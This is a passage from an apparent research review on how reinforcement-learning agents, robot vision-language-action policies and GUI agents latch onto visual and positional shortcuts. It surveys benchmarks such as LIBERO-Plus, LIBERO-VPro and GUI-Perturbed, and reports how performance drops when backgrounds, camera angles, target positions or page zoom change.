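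### Learning the wrong goal

An agent can also confuse its goal with the place where the goal usually is. In the platform game *CoinRun*, the agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin, which is always at the far end in ordinary training. Delfosse and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Langosco and colleagues, which found that agents had learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin. In this kind of failure, called goal misgeneralization, the agent still moves competently in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

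*CoinRun* generates many different levels and varies their scenery, so its training images are far more diverse than those of an Atari game. Agents still learned to go to the end of the level rather than to the coin, because both rules earn the same reward as long as the coin is always at the end, however much the rest of the level changes. Similarly, the cue in the earlier two-input model kept its influence when no training example contradicted it.

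### Agents that receive objects instead of pixels

One response to these failures is to give the agent a simpler description of the screen. An object-centric agent receives information about the objects in a scene, such as their positions, instead of the full image. OCCAM, a method from Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, keeps the input as an image but blacks out everything outside the rectangles around the objects. Its "object mask" version preserves the objects' appearance, while its "binary mask" version makes each rectangle plain white. The researchers compared both versions with ordinary greyscale images and with a list of numbers giving each object's properties, training all the agents with PPO on the original games.

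| Change | Full image | Object masks | Binary masks | List of properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: one red and one blue boxer | 96 → −2 | 97 → 77 | 99 → 96 | 100 → 100 |
| Breakout: ball and paddle are red | 290 → 52 | 324 → 171 | 360 → 349 | 49 → 47 |
| River Raid: new colours | 7,849 → 393 | 7,938 → 7,674 | 8,077 → 8,179 | 3,934 → 3,583 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 32 → 7 | 33 → 0 | 33 → 0 | 30 → 0 |
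| River Raid: straight river | 7,849 → 6,689 | 7,938 → 2,904 | 8,077 → 2,705 | 3,934 → 3,063 |
| Pong: opponent freezes | 21 → −4 | 21 → 20 | 21 → 11 | 21 → −21 |

The first three rows change only colours, and the performance of agents with binary masks or property lists hardly changed. For binary masks this is almost guaranteed, because a white rectangle looks the same whatever the colour of the object inside it. The agents also did not have to find the objects themselves, because the masks came from OCAtari, software that can read object positions from the game's memory. A detector that works from the image could miss a recoloured object, so the results show how the agents perform when object detection is nearly perfect.

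Changes to how the game plays still caused large drops in score. In *Freeway*, three of the four kinds of agent scored zero when the cars stopped. In *River Raid*, the masks hide the riverbanks, so masked agents had to learn the river's course from experience. They lost more than 60% of their score when the course changed, while agents that could see the banks lost only about 15%. Seeing the banks is essential on a new river, though it doesn't matter when only the game's colours change.

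The most surprising results came from Pong, where the agents with property lists lost every point against the frozen opponent. They did almost as badly when the researchers removed the opponent from the list. These agents received the positions of the ball and both paddles as separate numbers, with no clutter, so a clean description of the objects does not stop an agent from using the wrong one. The agents with object masks still won by 20. The researchers suggest that the convolutional networks in these agents give more weight to nearby details, and that the ball is close to the agent's own paddle when it matters most. That explanation is plausible but untested, and the advantage did not extend to most other changes in play.

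The 2025 HackAtari study reached a similar conclusion with more games. Its most robust object-centric agents, called SCoBots, choose actions with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on the objects' properties. Their performance fell by less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games. Blüml and colleagues still found large drops for every object-centric method under most gameplay changes.

### Distracting backgrounds, colours and camera angles

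Researchers were concerned about the plain visuals of these training environments before HackAtari. In *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wu and Pineau (2018) noted that some Atari games have less than 100 kilobytes of source code, so their images contain very little of the variety a robot's camera would record. They inserted videos of real scenes behind Atari games, and in place of the floor in simulated walking and swimming tasks. The video doesn't affect the game, but it has far more structure than random noise, and researchers can test agents on videos kept out of training. Zhang and colleagues concluded that understanding images was still difficult for algorithms that had achieved record Atari scores.

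*The Distracting Control Suite* later combined video backgrounds with changes to colours and camera position. In the original DeepMind Control Suite, the camera, lighting and background are fixed, so every change in the image comes from something relevant to the task, such as a moving leg. Training on such images therefore does not teach a network to ignore irrelevant changes.

The researchers trained agents without distractors, then added one kind at a time, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best agents lost half their score when the background video had a blending weight of less than 0.1, which makes it only faintly visible. They also lost half at a camera setting of 0.2, which lets the camera swing up to 18 degrees and move up to 10% closer or 30% further away. They were much less sensitive to colour, losing half their score at a setting of 0.6. This differs from the Atari results, perhaps because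 most of these tasks show a single figure and the agent doesn't need colour to tell it from an opponent.

They then trained and tested agents with all three distractors together. The easy setting uses four videos and small changes in colour and camera, while the medium setting uses eight videos and changes twice as large. The distractors change only between episodes in the static version and continuously in the moving version. The agents used two reinforcement learning algorithms, SAC and QT-Opt, both with randomly cropped training images. Scores are averages over six tasks, each with a maximum of 1,000.

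| Setting | SAC | QT-Opt |
|---|---|---|
| No distractors | 836 | 820 |
| Easy, static | 182 | 317 |
| Easy, moving | 270 | 343 |
| Medium, static | 113 | 165 |
| Medium, moving | 89 | 103 |

The two algorithms performed about equally well without distractors, but QT-Opt was clearly better in the easy setting, so a ranking based on clean images may not hold in more realistic conditions. In the medium setting with moving distractors, both algorithms did little better than agents whose camera pointed away from the scene.

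Combining the distractors also lowered scores more than their separate effects would predict. In the easy moving setting, QT-Opt kept 80% of its clean score with only camera changes, 97% with only colour changes and 87% with only videos. If these effects were independent, it would have kept about 68% with all three, but it kept 42%. Testing one distractor at a time can therefore make an agent seem more robust than it is.

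Training with distractors helped with backgrounds and, to a lesser extent, with camera position, but it did little for colour. Adding more training videos improved performance on new videos only up to a point. These low scores measure how hard it is to learn a task among distractors but do not show that the agents used the videos as cues. Testing agents that trained without distractors is closer to the problem of fixed visuals, because it shows how an agent reacts when something that never changed in training begins to change.

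### How training brightness affects later robustness

The colours used in training can also affect what an agent learns. In *Visual Bias in Simulated Users*, Selder, Beylier and colleagues (2026) studied agents that control a realistic model of a human arm. Designers can use such agents to try out an interface before testing it on people. The researchers trained 247 agents to point at a target or follow a moving one, each with a different combination of brightness levels for the objects, the background and any distractor. The agents saw small greyscale images in which 0 is black and 1 is white.

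Without distractors, agents trained with black objects on a black background performed best on their training images. They were also the least robust, and even small changes in brightness made their pointing success fall sharply. Selder and colleagues suggest, without having tested it directly, that these agents may have learned to treat every pixel with a value above zero as part of an object. This would work as long as lighting made the objects slightly brighter than pure black, but fail as soon as the background became grey.

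Agents coped better with new brightness levels when the objects and background kept their brightness order, for example when objects that were darker than the background in training were still darker in the test. This might also explain part of the drop in Boxing, because Atari agents usually see greyscale images, in which a red boxer is much darker than a white one and may no longer be brighter than the ring.

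The effect of a distractor depended on whether it moved. In the pointing task, a stationary distractor had the same shape as the target, so the agent could tell them apart only by brightness, and performance fell as their brightness became more similar. Brightness is a core feature in that task, so an agent is right to depend on it. When the distractor moved, the agent could use motion instead, and the distractor's brightness hardly affected performance.

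Selder and colleagues repeated only their first pointing experiments with different starting weights, and they scored each pointing agent on 20 trials, so small differences between individual agents mean little. The evidence that agents trained on black are fragile is more convincing because the fragility appeared in both tasks. They recommend training with intermediate greys and testing each agent at several brightness levels. Otherwise, a designer who uses such an agent to compare a dark interface with a light one might measure the effect of the agent's training colours instead of the quality of the design.

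## Robot policies: tolerance of clutter, reliance on position

Most VLAs start from a vision-language model that already relates images to text. Developers then train it on demonstrations, which are recordings of a robot carrying out a task. Each moment of a recording includes the camera images, the written instruction and the movement that followed, and the model learns to output that movement. Training usually has two stages. OpenVLA, for example, first learned from more than 970,000 recordings of many kinds of robot, according to Fei and colleagues. Developers then fine-tuned it on small sets of demonstrations for particular tasks.

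For tests in simulation, the second set often comes from LIBERO, the environment in which Xing and colleagues studied the viewpoint shortcut. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) counted 79 papers that reported LIBERO results in March 2026 alone. *DIVA* (2026) describes the four suites of ten tasks that researchers usually test on. Each task in LIBERO-Object involves a different object. In LIBERO-Spatial, the target's location distinguishes it, for instance from an identical bowl. LIBERO-Goal sets ten goals in one unchanging scene, and tasks in LIBERO-Long combine several steps.

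The test tasks closely resemble the training tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, point out that each test repeats a training task's instruction, objects and scene, with only slight changes in where things start. Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, measured these changes in LIBERO-Object. In six of its ten tasks, the target is in exactly the same place in all 50 starting arrangements, and in the other four it moves by at most 1.9 cm. All of these positions are within 5 mm of a starting position in the demonstrations. A policy could therefore pass many of the tests by relying on a positional prior, a learned expectation that the target is where it was in training. (GUI agents can have the same expectation about buttons.)

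Jiang and colleagues showed that a policy can score highly on LIBERO without a large model, earlier robot training or written instructions. Their model had about 90 million parameters and received a task number instead of an instruction. It succeeded 99.0% of the time on LIBERO-Spatial, 100% on Object, 98.8% on Goal and 92.4% on Long. The first three figures are within one percentage point of the best published results, though the researchers tuned the model for each suite and reported results from its best saved version. They acknowledge that a capable policy would also score highly, so a high LIBERO score does not show whether a policy can cope with anything new.

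### Seven changes to LIBERO

Fei and colleagues made LIBERO-Plus by altering LIBERO's tasks in seven ways. They tested ten released or retrained models that had not seen the altered versions. The table gives success rates for five of these models, including a version of OpenVLA-OFT that the researchers trained without the robot's wrist camera.

| Change | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | π0 | UniVLA |
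|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 97.1% | 95.3% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Background texture | 25.3% | 92.4% | 92.5% | 78.5% | 80.0% |
| Object layout | 31.6% | 77.1% | 72.3% | 70.4% | 34.3% |
| Lighting | 4.4% | 85.8% | 68.2% | 79.6% | 59.1% |
| Blur and other image noise | 19.3% | 76.7% | 51.4% | 79.4% | 25.3% |
| Position of the outside camera | 1.1% | 59.7% | 16.8% | 15.8% | 4.3% |
| Starting pose of the arm | 4.1% | 37.2% | 43.7% | 6.6% | 50.3% |
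| Reworded instruction | 26.8% | 81.5% | 73.2% | 61.0% | 71.8% |

New textures on the walls, floor or table lowered OpenVLA's success rate by 51.2 percentage points, but OpenVLA-OFT's by only 4.7. The most likely cause of the difference is the fine-tuning method, which differs between the two models in several ways, including how the model outputs movements. The wrist camera does not explain the difference, because the version of OpenVLA-OFT without it lost 2.8 points. That version also started from OpenVLA's weights, so the first stage of training does not explain it either.

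Part of OpenVLA's drop in performance may come from the text of the instructions rather than from visual changes. Ide and colleagues report that LIBERO-Plus adds technical parameters, such as camera settings, to the end of 84.7% of its instructions. Removing this text raised the success rates of two small models by up to 51.7 points, while those of the other eight models changed by at most 8.2 points. Those eight included OpenVLA-OFT and π0, but the study did not test the original OpenVLA.

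Newer models succeed almost as often when the background changes. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested π0.5, the successor to π0, and GR00T-N1.7, NVIDIA's robot model, on LIBERO-Plus. With new backgrounds, they succeeded 95.8% and 93.7% of the time, respectively, compared with averages of 96.5% and 97.9% on ordinary LIBERO. Changes to the layout lowered their success rates further, to 86.5% and 74.9%, and widened the gap between the two models.

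The layout tests either add irrelevant objects from a set of 416 or change the target's position or orientation. Fei and colleagues scored the two kinds separately and found that added objects lowered the success of π0, UniVLA and three other models only slightly, while moving the target lowered it greatly. They conclude that the policies had learned where the target usually is, not how to recognise it wherever it appears.

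### What the wrist camera adds

Changes in lighting lowered OpenVLA-OFT's score by 11 points with its wrist camera and 27 without it. Fei and colleagues suggest that the wrist camera's close-up view stays fairly stable when the light changes. Their blackout test, described earlier, supports this: three policies still often succeeded without the outside view.

The policies failed almost completely without any camera, so they were not replaying a memorised movement from start to finish. But the partial blackout doesn't show that the wrist view is enough to find the target, because in a fixed layout a policy could move to roughly the usual place and use the wrist camera only for the last few centimetres.

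Models also differ in which camera they depend on. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026), a benchmark that alters a policy's visual input during a task, removed one view at a time. π0.5 succeeded 43.3% of the time with only the wrist view and 2.2% with only the outside view, but for another model, LaWAM, the figures were 0.9% and 35.0%. On a physical arm, π0.5 succeeded in only one of 20 trials when the outside image was black.

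A second camera doesn't guarantee that a policy can cope when the view from the first camera changes. LIBERO-Plus moves only the outside camera and leaves the wrist camera in its usual place on the arm, yet the success rate of π0, which uses both cameras, fell from 94.2% to 15.8%.

### Moving the target

A policy may fail to reach a moved object simply because the new position is too difficult. To guard against this, Ide and colleagues moved the target 4 to 12 cm and kept only positions where a separate policy succeeded at least 75% of the time. In LIBERO-Object, 27 of the 50 combinations of task and shift met this threshold.

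| Policy | Usual positions | New positions |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 87.3% | 12.9% |
| X-VLA | 97.8% | 22.1% |
| SmolVLA | 94.3% | 36.9% |
| π0.5 | 98.2% | 89.5% |

X-VLA and π0.5 score almost the same on the standard test but 67 points apart at the new positions. In one task, moving the target by 8 cm reduced X-VLA's success rate from 100% to 0%.

For this comparison, each policy carried out ten movements, lasting half a second in total, before taking new images. The researchers' π0.5 configuration defaults to fifty movements, or 2.5 seconds. With that default, it succeeded only 40.2% of the time at the new positions and 85.7% at the usual ones. Some apparent reliance on position can therefore come from acting too long on old images. This does not explain X-VLA's failures, because it succeeded about 22% of the time at the new positions both with ten movements and with its default of thirty.

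A moved target also requires a movement that the policy never practised, so a policy could in principle recognise the target in its new place and still be unable to reach it. A recoloured target requires no new movement, which *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) gives as a reason why policies cope well with new object appearances.

The arm's behavior when it fails helps separate these explanations. Zhou and colleagues found that it often went to the target's training position. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the gripper closed where the bottle usually stood, and when they put a can of soup there instead, it picked up the soup. These two tests are weaker evidence than the first finding, because no action could satisfy the instruction and the policy had never learned to refuse.

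Averages over many kinds of change can hide this failure. *RageVLA* (2026) points out that OpenVLA scores 0.52 overall on LIBERO-PRO, although it solved none of the tests that moved objects or changed the task.

### A distractor in the target's usual place

LIBERO-VPro compares six kinds of distractor. Four resemble the target in category, colour, shape or use. The fifth takes the target's usual place while the target sits elsewhere, and the sixth blocks the arm's usual path. The researchers tested three VLAs and three world-action models, which also learn to predict how the scene will change. The table shows five of the six.

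| Distractor | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | FastWAM | LingBot-VA | LaWAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0% | 97.2% | 98.8% | 97.0% | 98.5% |
| Same category | 80.0% | 88.3% | 92.3% | 92.3% | 88.8% |
| Same colour | 92.8% | 93.0% | 94.5% | 91.5% | 94.0% |
| Same shape | 88.5% | 91.8% | 92.8% | 92.5% | 90.8% |
| Same use | 93.3% | 94.3% | 94.3% | 86.8% | 94.3% |
| Same position | 4.3% | 22.3% | 4.8% | 8.0% | 14.5% |
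| In the usual path | 31.8% | 36.0% | 38.5% | 47.5% | 34.8% |

A distractor of the target's colour lowered these models' scores by about 4 to 6 points, while one in the target's usual position lowered them by 75 to 94. The gripper also touched the distractor and nothing else far more often when the distractor was in the usual position than when it only shared the target's colour or shape. This is direct evidence that many arms went to the wrong object, which makes it less likely that they found the target but could not reach it.

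Results with a blocked path are harder to interpret because the obstacle makes the task physically more difficult, so even a policy that located everything correctly might do worse.

The same-position test both moves the target and fills the space it left. Filling the space may matter more for π0.5, which succeeded 22.3% of the time here but 89.5% in tests by Ide and colleagues, where the target moved and nothing took its place. The two studies used different tasks, distances and settings, so the comparison is only suggestive. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026), researchers tested the effect of movement alone by moving three LIBERO-Goal objects, including a bowl and a wine bottle, to six new locations each and leaving their usual places empty. They attribute the failures to instruction shortcuts, in which the task's wording triggers a learned movement despite what the cameras show.

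This can be reconciled with the earlier finding that OpenVLA-OFT largely ignored its instructions, because that result came from LIBERO-Object, where the scene already reveals the task. In LIBERO-Goal the scene is always the same, so only the instruction identifies the task. When Ide and colleagues gave policies the instruction for another LIBERO-Goal task, every policy tested did the new task in 76% to 99% of trials and never did the original one. A policy can thus follow instructions well and still use them as a cue to a fixed location.

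The same-position distractor was just as damaging in physical trials. LIBERO-VPro reports 200 trials on a Franka Research 3 arm, ten for each combination of two policies, two tasks and five conditions. In a pick-and-place task, π0.5 succeeded in all ten ordinary trials but in only one with the distractor. In the second task, moving a box from one side to the other, it went from ten successes to none. LaWAM went from eight successes to none in both tasks. Ten trials are too few to measure a success rate precisely, since a policy that succeeds 25% of the time would fail all ten about 6% of the time, but they leave little doubt that drops this large are real.

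LIBERO-VPro also changed the starting scene but not the instruction, for instance by closing a container the arm had to put something into. π0.5's success fell to 64.8% after such changes and to 30.3% when an object started in a different pose. Some of these tasks need extra movements, so a lower score is not surprising. But when the researchers only made the same states look ambiguous, success was 97.1% and 83.7%, respectively, so the drop still shows that the policy often failed to adjust its routine.

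### Success with the target hidden

A policy that can pick up an object its cameras don't show must be getting the object's location from another source. LIBERO-VPro tests for this by covering the target in the camera images. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 91.3% of the time and π0.5 93.4%. These averages include masks that covered only a quarter, half or three-quarters of the target, and masks that appeared or disappeared around the moment of grasping, so success was probably lower when the target was completely hidden throughout.

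The missing information could come from a positional prior, because the target was in its usual place. It could also come from the mask, which marks the target's location by covering it, much as the holes left by cut-out objects helped the classifiers in *Noise or Signal*. The same-position distractor test makes the positional prior more likely, because a policy that took the location from the current image should have followed the target when it moved. The two tests are most informative together because masking hides the target in its usual position, while the distractor test leaves it visible but moves it.

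Covering the area around the gripper did much more harm, so these policies depend more on the image of the gripper than on the image of the target. Masks over the gripper and the points where it touches objects reduced average success to 47.5% for π0.5 and 16.2% for OpenVLA-OFT. The mask over the gripper itself was the most damaging for all six models.

### Colour, texture and clutter in other tests

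In *Colosseum V2*, Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of visual changes in a different simulator. They trained π0.5 and a smaller policy, ACT, on 100 unaltered demonstrations for each of 28 tasks, some for one arm and some for two. They then changed the colours and textures of the objects, table and background, altered the light and camera, and added distractor objects. On average, these changes reduced π0.5's success by 7.7% on the one-arm tasks and 9.9% on the two-arm tasks, and ACT's by 28.6% and 29.1%.

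Morgan and colleagues attribute π0.5's advantage to its pretraining, which included images from the web, and to its larger image encoder. ACT had no pretraining and an encoder with about 11 million parameters, compared with about 400 million for π0.5, so the comparison cannot separate the two causes. π0.5 also succeeded less often on the unaltered tasks, averaging 21.2% on one-arm tasks and 12.6% on two-arm tasks, against 29.2% and 44.5% for ACT, so its success rate had less room to fall.

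Randomising the objects' starting poses reduced π0.5's success by 12.9% with one arm and 51.4% with two, more than the average visual change did. ACT's success fell by 21.8% and 40.9%. With one arm, ACT lost more to changes in appearance than to changes in position. Other policies' tolerance of new colours and textures may depend on visual pretraining that ACT did not have.

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) placed one, three or five extra objects at random in LIBERO scenes, but did not test colours or textures. Seven VLAs kept 78% of their original success on average, more than under any of the benchmark's other 21 kinds of change. However, π0.5 did worst with the fewest added objects. It succeeded 97.0% of the time in clean scenes, 75.5% with one added object, 82.0% with three and 93.0% with five. With 200 trials at each level, chance is very unlikely to explain the rise from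 75.5% to 93.0%.

Compressing the camera images as high-quality JPEGs, which barely changes them, also reduced π0.5's success to 74.5%. Several other alterations, in their mildest form, reduced it to within a few points of that figure. Such similar losses suggest that the clean and altered runs differed in some way besides the intended change. The safest conclusion from LIBERO-MOR is that five extra objects do not necessarily do much harm.

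The studies also differ in their distractors and cameras. LIBERO-MOR places objects anywhere they don't collide with others, so few are likely to be confused with the target or to stand in its usual place. LIBERO-VPro is a more severe test because it selects objects that compete with the target. The policies in Colosseum V2 received images from two outside cameras and one on each wrist, while OpenVLA had a single outside view.

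### Policies trained on wider data

Most of these policies had been fine-tuned on a simulator where the layout hardly varies, which can itself create a positional prior. Ide and colleagues further fine-tuned a LIBERO-trained version of π0.5 on single tasks. On one task, success at the usual positions stayed at 100%, while success at new positions fell from 93.3% to 34.7%. Success at new positions fell in all 21 combinations of three tasks and seven training methods. When they used LIBERO's own human demonstrations instead of scripted ones, the average drop was only 6.6 points. A developer who adapts a general policy to one workbench where the parts are always in the same places could cause the same damage without noticing it in tests on that workbench.

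More varied training data mainly improves robustness to the factors that vary in it. Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional recordings from altered LIBERO scenes. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera, but only from 68.7% to 77.6% with altered layouts. The new recordings included added objects but no moved targets, because the researchers could not reliably generate successful movements to new positions.

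The training data for CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, show blocks in many places on a table, but its standard test always puts them in the same places. When Jiang and colleagues moved the blocks to other positions within the training range, the average number of tasks X-VLA completed in a chain of five fell from 4.17 to 3.14, a relative degradation of 25%. On LIBERO-Object, where the target had hardly moved in training, X-VLA's relative degradation at new positions was 77%. The benchmarks differ in other ways, and the LIBERO positions were outside the training range, but the smaller loss on CALVIN is what we would expect if varied training positions weaken the prior without removing it.

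## GUI agents when the interface changes its appearance

A GUI agent works in a loop. Software sends a vision-language model a screenshot, the user's instruction and a record of earlier steps. The model writes its next action as text, such as a click at the point (639, 438), and the software performs the action and takes another screenshot. The model has to decide what to do next, such as pressing "Submit", and then find the button on the screen. Visual cues have the most direct influence on this second step, which is called grounding. The model may find the button by its label, but also by its colour, its shape or the place where such buttons usually are.

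The model also has to convert the location of what it finds into pixel coordinates. It processes the screenshot as a grid of patches, and most models learn only implicitly how a patch's place in the grid relates to those coordinates. *Improving GUI Grounding with Explicit Position-to-Coordinate Mapping* (2025) describes this conversion as unstable. Its method gives the model explicit coordinate references, which helped most on screens with a higher resolution than those used in training. A model can therefore recognise the right button but click in the wrong place because the screen has an unfamiliar resolution.

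### Redesigns, themes and fonts

Companies redesign their websites, and users choose themes, zoom levels and font sizes. The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) lists other ordinary sources of variation, including translation, layouts that adapt to window size, slow connections, and A/B tests, in which a company shows different visitors different versions of a page.

*TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) tests agents on an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each built in six versions based on different eras of web design. The content and the 231 goals stay the same across versions. Agents that used screenshots were vulnerable to the changes, and agents that read a text version of the page became brittle after fine-tuning on a single design. The designs also differ in how they work (some older ones put the search box at the bottom of the page, for example), so a lower score on one version may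 reflect an unfamiliar procedure as well as an unfamiliar appearance.

In *OpenApps*, Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025) varied the appearance and content of six simple apps, including a calendar and a messenger. In their main tests, they made one change at a time, such as a dark theme or German text. Seven agents attempted fifteen short tasks, such as adding an item to a to-do list. The table gives average success under the appearance changes for three of the agents.

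| Appearance | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | UI-TARS-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 75% | 78% | 41% |
| Black and white | 77% | 82% | 42% |
| Handwriting-style font | 76% | 84% | 43% |
| Dark theme | 69% | 81% | 5% |

The dark theme made UI-TARS-1.5, a small open model specialised in operating interfaces, fail almost completely. Claude and GPT-4o also received a text description of the page's elements, while UI-TARS-1.5 had only the screenshot, so the table doesn't show that the larger models are better at reading dark screens.

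Ullrich and colleagues suggest that the dark theme's lower contrast caused the failure, but their separate test at several resolutions makes this doubtful. With the dark theme, UI-TARS-1.5 succeeded 6% of the time at 1920 by 1080 pixels and 61% of the time at 1280 by 720, compared with 69% and 63% with the default theme. Low contrast alone should have caused trouble at both resolutions. Testing at a single resolution can therefore be misleading, as testing with a single colour palette could be in *River Raid*.

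### Zoom, style and text size

GUI-Perturbed, released in April 2026, tests some of these changes separately. Wang and colleagues took 390 steps from recorded web tasks and tested three open models on a single click for each step. The models have about seven billion parameters each. Qwen2.5-VL is a general vision-language model, UI-TARS-1.5 builds on it with extensive training on interfaces, and GTA1 builds on UI-TARS-1.5 with reinforcement learning that rewards clicks on the target.

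Each item had a direct instruction, such as "click on the 'Submit' button", and a relational one, such as "click on the button above 'Email'". The models answered both kinds with and without writing out their reasoning first, giving 12 comparisons per alteration. The table shows accuracy averaged over the two reasoning settings.

| Model | Direct, original | Direct, 70% zoom | Relational, original | Relational, 70% zoom |
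|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 86.9% | 83.6% | 45.0% | 40.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 91.0% | 84.9% | 35.0% | 29.6% |
| GTA1 | 92.8% | 89.2% | 65.8% | 57.8% |

Zooming out to 70% lowered accuracy by about 3 to 8 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant in 9 of the 12 comparisons. Restyling the page had a significant effect in only one comparison, which is weak evidence because chance alone would produce about 0.6 significant results in 12 tests. Smaller text had no significant effect in any comparison.

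Restyling still changed many individual answers. Across the 12 comparisons, each alteration had 4,680 pairs of answers:

| Alteration | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Flip rate | Net drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% zoom | 485 | 241 | 15.5% | 5.2 points |
| New style | 378 | 320 | 14.9% | 1.2 points |
| Smaller text | 267 | 233 | 10.7% | 0.7 points |

Restyling changed about one outcome in seven, almost as many as zooming did, but the gains nearly cancelled out the losses. Someone who uses an agent for one routine task may find that it stops working after a redesign, even if the agent's average accuracy stays the same. A few of these outcomes would probably have changed without restyling. Two evaluations of UI-TARS-1.5 on the original screenshots gave average accuracies of 63.0% and 63.3%, so its answers seem to vary slightly between runs.

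The models' difficulty with relational instructions is a separate weakness. Even on the original pages, they were 27 to 56 points less accurate when the instruction described the target by its position relative to another element.

### Did the models memorise positions?

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised where elements appear at a fixed scale. Their most direct evidence is that, after zooming, models sometimes clicked on whatever was now in the target's old position. A positional prior would produce this error, just as it led robot arms to reach for an object's usual place. But the paper doesn't count these clicks, so they may explain only a small part of the drop.

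The restyled pages are some evidence against this explanation. Their buttons were in a new order, which should have hurt a model that relied on memorised positions, yet the net drop was small. This isn't conclusive, because shuffling may have left many targets close to where they were.

Smaller targets could also explain the zoom effect. Suppose a model aims at the centre of a button 40 pixels tall, and its vertical error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 12 pixels. About 90% of its clicks land within the button's height. At 70% zoom the button is 28 pixels tall, and if the error distribution stays the same, the figure falls to about 76%, even though the model has memorised nothing about the page.

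Text also becomes harder to read at 70% zoom. The version with smaller text does not rule this out as a cause, because it reduced text only to 80% of its size and never below 11 pixels. In that version, 16-pixel text shrank to 12.8 pixels, compared with 11.2 pixels at 70% zoom.

A better test of position would move the target without shrinking it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *ScreenHaystack* with five models, including UI-TARS-1.5 and GTA1. They first placed simple icons at 1,600 positions on ten screenshots and recorded how often each model clicked them correctly. They called the fifth of positions where a model did worst its blind zone. They then took screenshots from ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark of professional software, and shifted each one so that the target entered or left this zone. Anything pushed off one edge reappeared at the opposite edge.

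Moving targets into the blind zone lowered accuracy by 17.6 points on average, with drops of 28.8 points for UI-TARS-1.5 and 30.2 for GTA1. Moving targets out of the zone raised accuracy by 8.1 points on average. Shifts that kept the target on the same side of the boundary changed accuracy by less than one point on average, so the broken-up look of the shifted screenshots cannot explain the larger effects.

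Position therefore matters a great deal for these models even when the target's size stays the same. A blind zone is a part of the screen where a model is bad at clicking anything. This differs from a positional prior, where the model associates a particular button with a particular place.

Li and colleagues showed that gaps in the training data can create such weak areas. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B to click an icon, leaving out examples with certain horizontal positions, certain vertical positions, or a particular combination of the two. When they tested it across the whole screen, accuracy was 94.4% and 95.3% in the first two cases but 77.4% in the third. The model apparently handled gaps along one axis better than a missing region. Data from real interfaces also has gaps, because menus and toolbars appear in some parts of the screen far more often than in others. Li and colleagues could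 not inspect the released models' training data, so they don't know how much such gaps contribute to the blind zones.

Other evidence suggests that models do have expectations about position. *GUI-Primitives* (2026) found a bias towards the left in 15 of 19 models and suggested that it arises because frequently used controls tend to be on the left in Western software. However, the models in GUI-Perturbed were more accurate on instructions containing "right" than on those containing "left" or "above", so the direction of any bias seems to depend on the test.

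Memorised positions are therefore a plausible but unproven cause of the zoom effect. Wang and colleagues could test this with their existing data by comparing the number of wrong clicks on zoomed pages that landed in the target's old location with the number that landed in similar areas elsewhere.

### Fine-tuning on altered pages

If fixed screenshots cause the problem, training on altered ones might help. Wang and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to fine-tune UI-TARS-1.5 on pages altered in the same ways as the test pages. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and learns a correction BA, which is added to W. In a rank-8 adapter, B has eight columns and A has eight rows, so for a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000 numbers, training adjusts 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. The whole adapter had 0.042% as many trainable parameters as the model.

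The comparison covered different alterations and amounts of data, as well as real interface data collected from existing datasets. The first column gives average accuracy on the original test pages.

| Training data | Accuracy, original pages | Drop from zoom, direct | Drop from zoom, relational |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 5.6 points | 5.4 points |
| 6,500 restyled | 63.1% | 5.8 points | 5.6 points |
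| 6,500 zoomed or with smaller text | 63.1% | 5.8 points | 6.0 points |
| 6,500 with all alterations | 63.1% | 5.5 points | 5.6 points |
| 25,000 with all alterations, one pass | 62.9% | 5.5 points | 5.4 points |
| 25,000 with all alterations, three passes | 61.4% | 5.9 points | 5.8 points |
| 25,000 real examples | 62.9% | 5.8 points | 5.4 points |

None of the training sets made the model noticeably more robust to zoom, not even those that contained zoomed pages. Wang and colleagues report that more data made the model worse, but the number of training passes also seems to matter. With 25,000 altered examples, accuracy on the original pages fell by 0.4 points after one pass and by 1.9 after three.

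In these experiments, a small adapter trained to imitate correct clicks did not fix the problem. Altered training data might still help, because the adapter may have been too small to learn the necessary change, or the training method may have been unsuitable. Training all the weights or rewarding successful clicks might work better. GTA1, which was trained with reinforcement learning, was much better than UI-TARS-1.5 at relational instructions, though it lost slightly more accuracy on them when the page was zoomed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one low-compute training recipe.

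They also tested only one family of small models and no leading commercial agents, so their results are weak evidence about how much zoom affects the strongest agents at the end of 2026.

### The same task for different users

Two people can use the same version of an app and see very different screens, because each has their own messages, recommendations and history. In *Can Agents Work for Everyone?*, Park, Shim and Gong (2026) created ten simulated users and filled ten mobile apps with content to match each user's interests, keeping the apps' structure and controls the same. They gave six agents 120 tasks for each user, such as opening a particular post or replying to a message.

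The agents completed 50.0% of the tasks on average, but each agent completed only 16.7% to 25.8% of the tasks for all ten users. That share would equal the average success rate if the task alone determined the outcome, and it would be about 0.1% if every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success. The results fall between these extremes, so the same agent can be reliable at a task for one user and unreliable for another.

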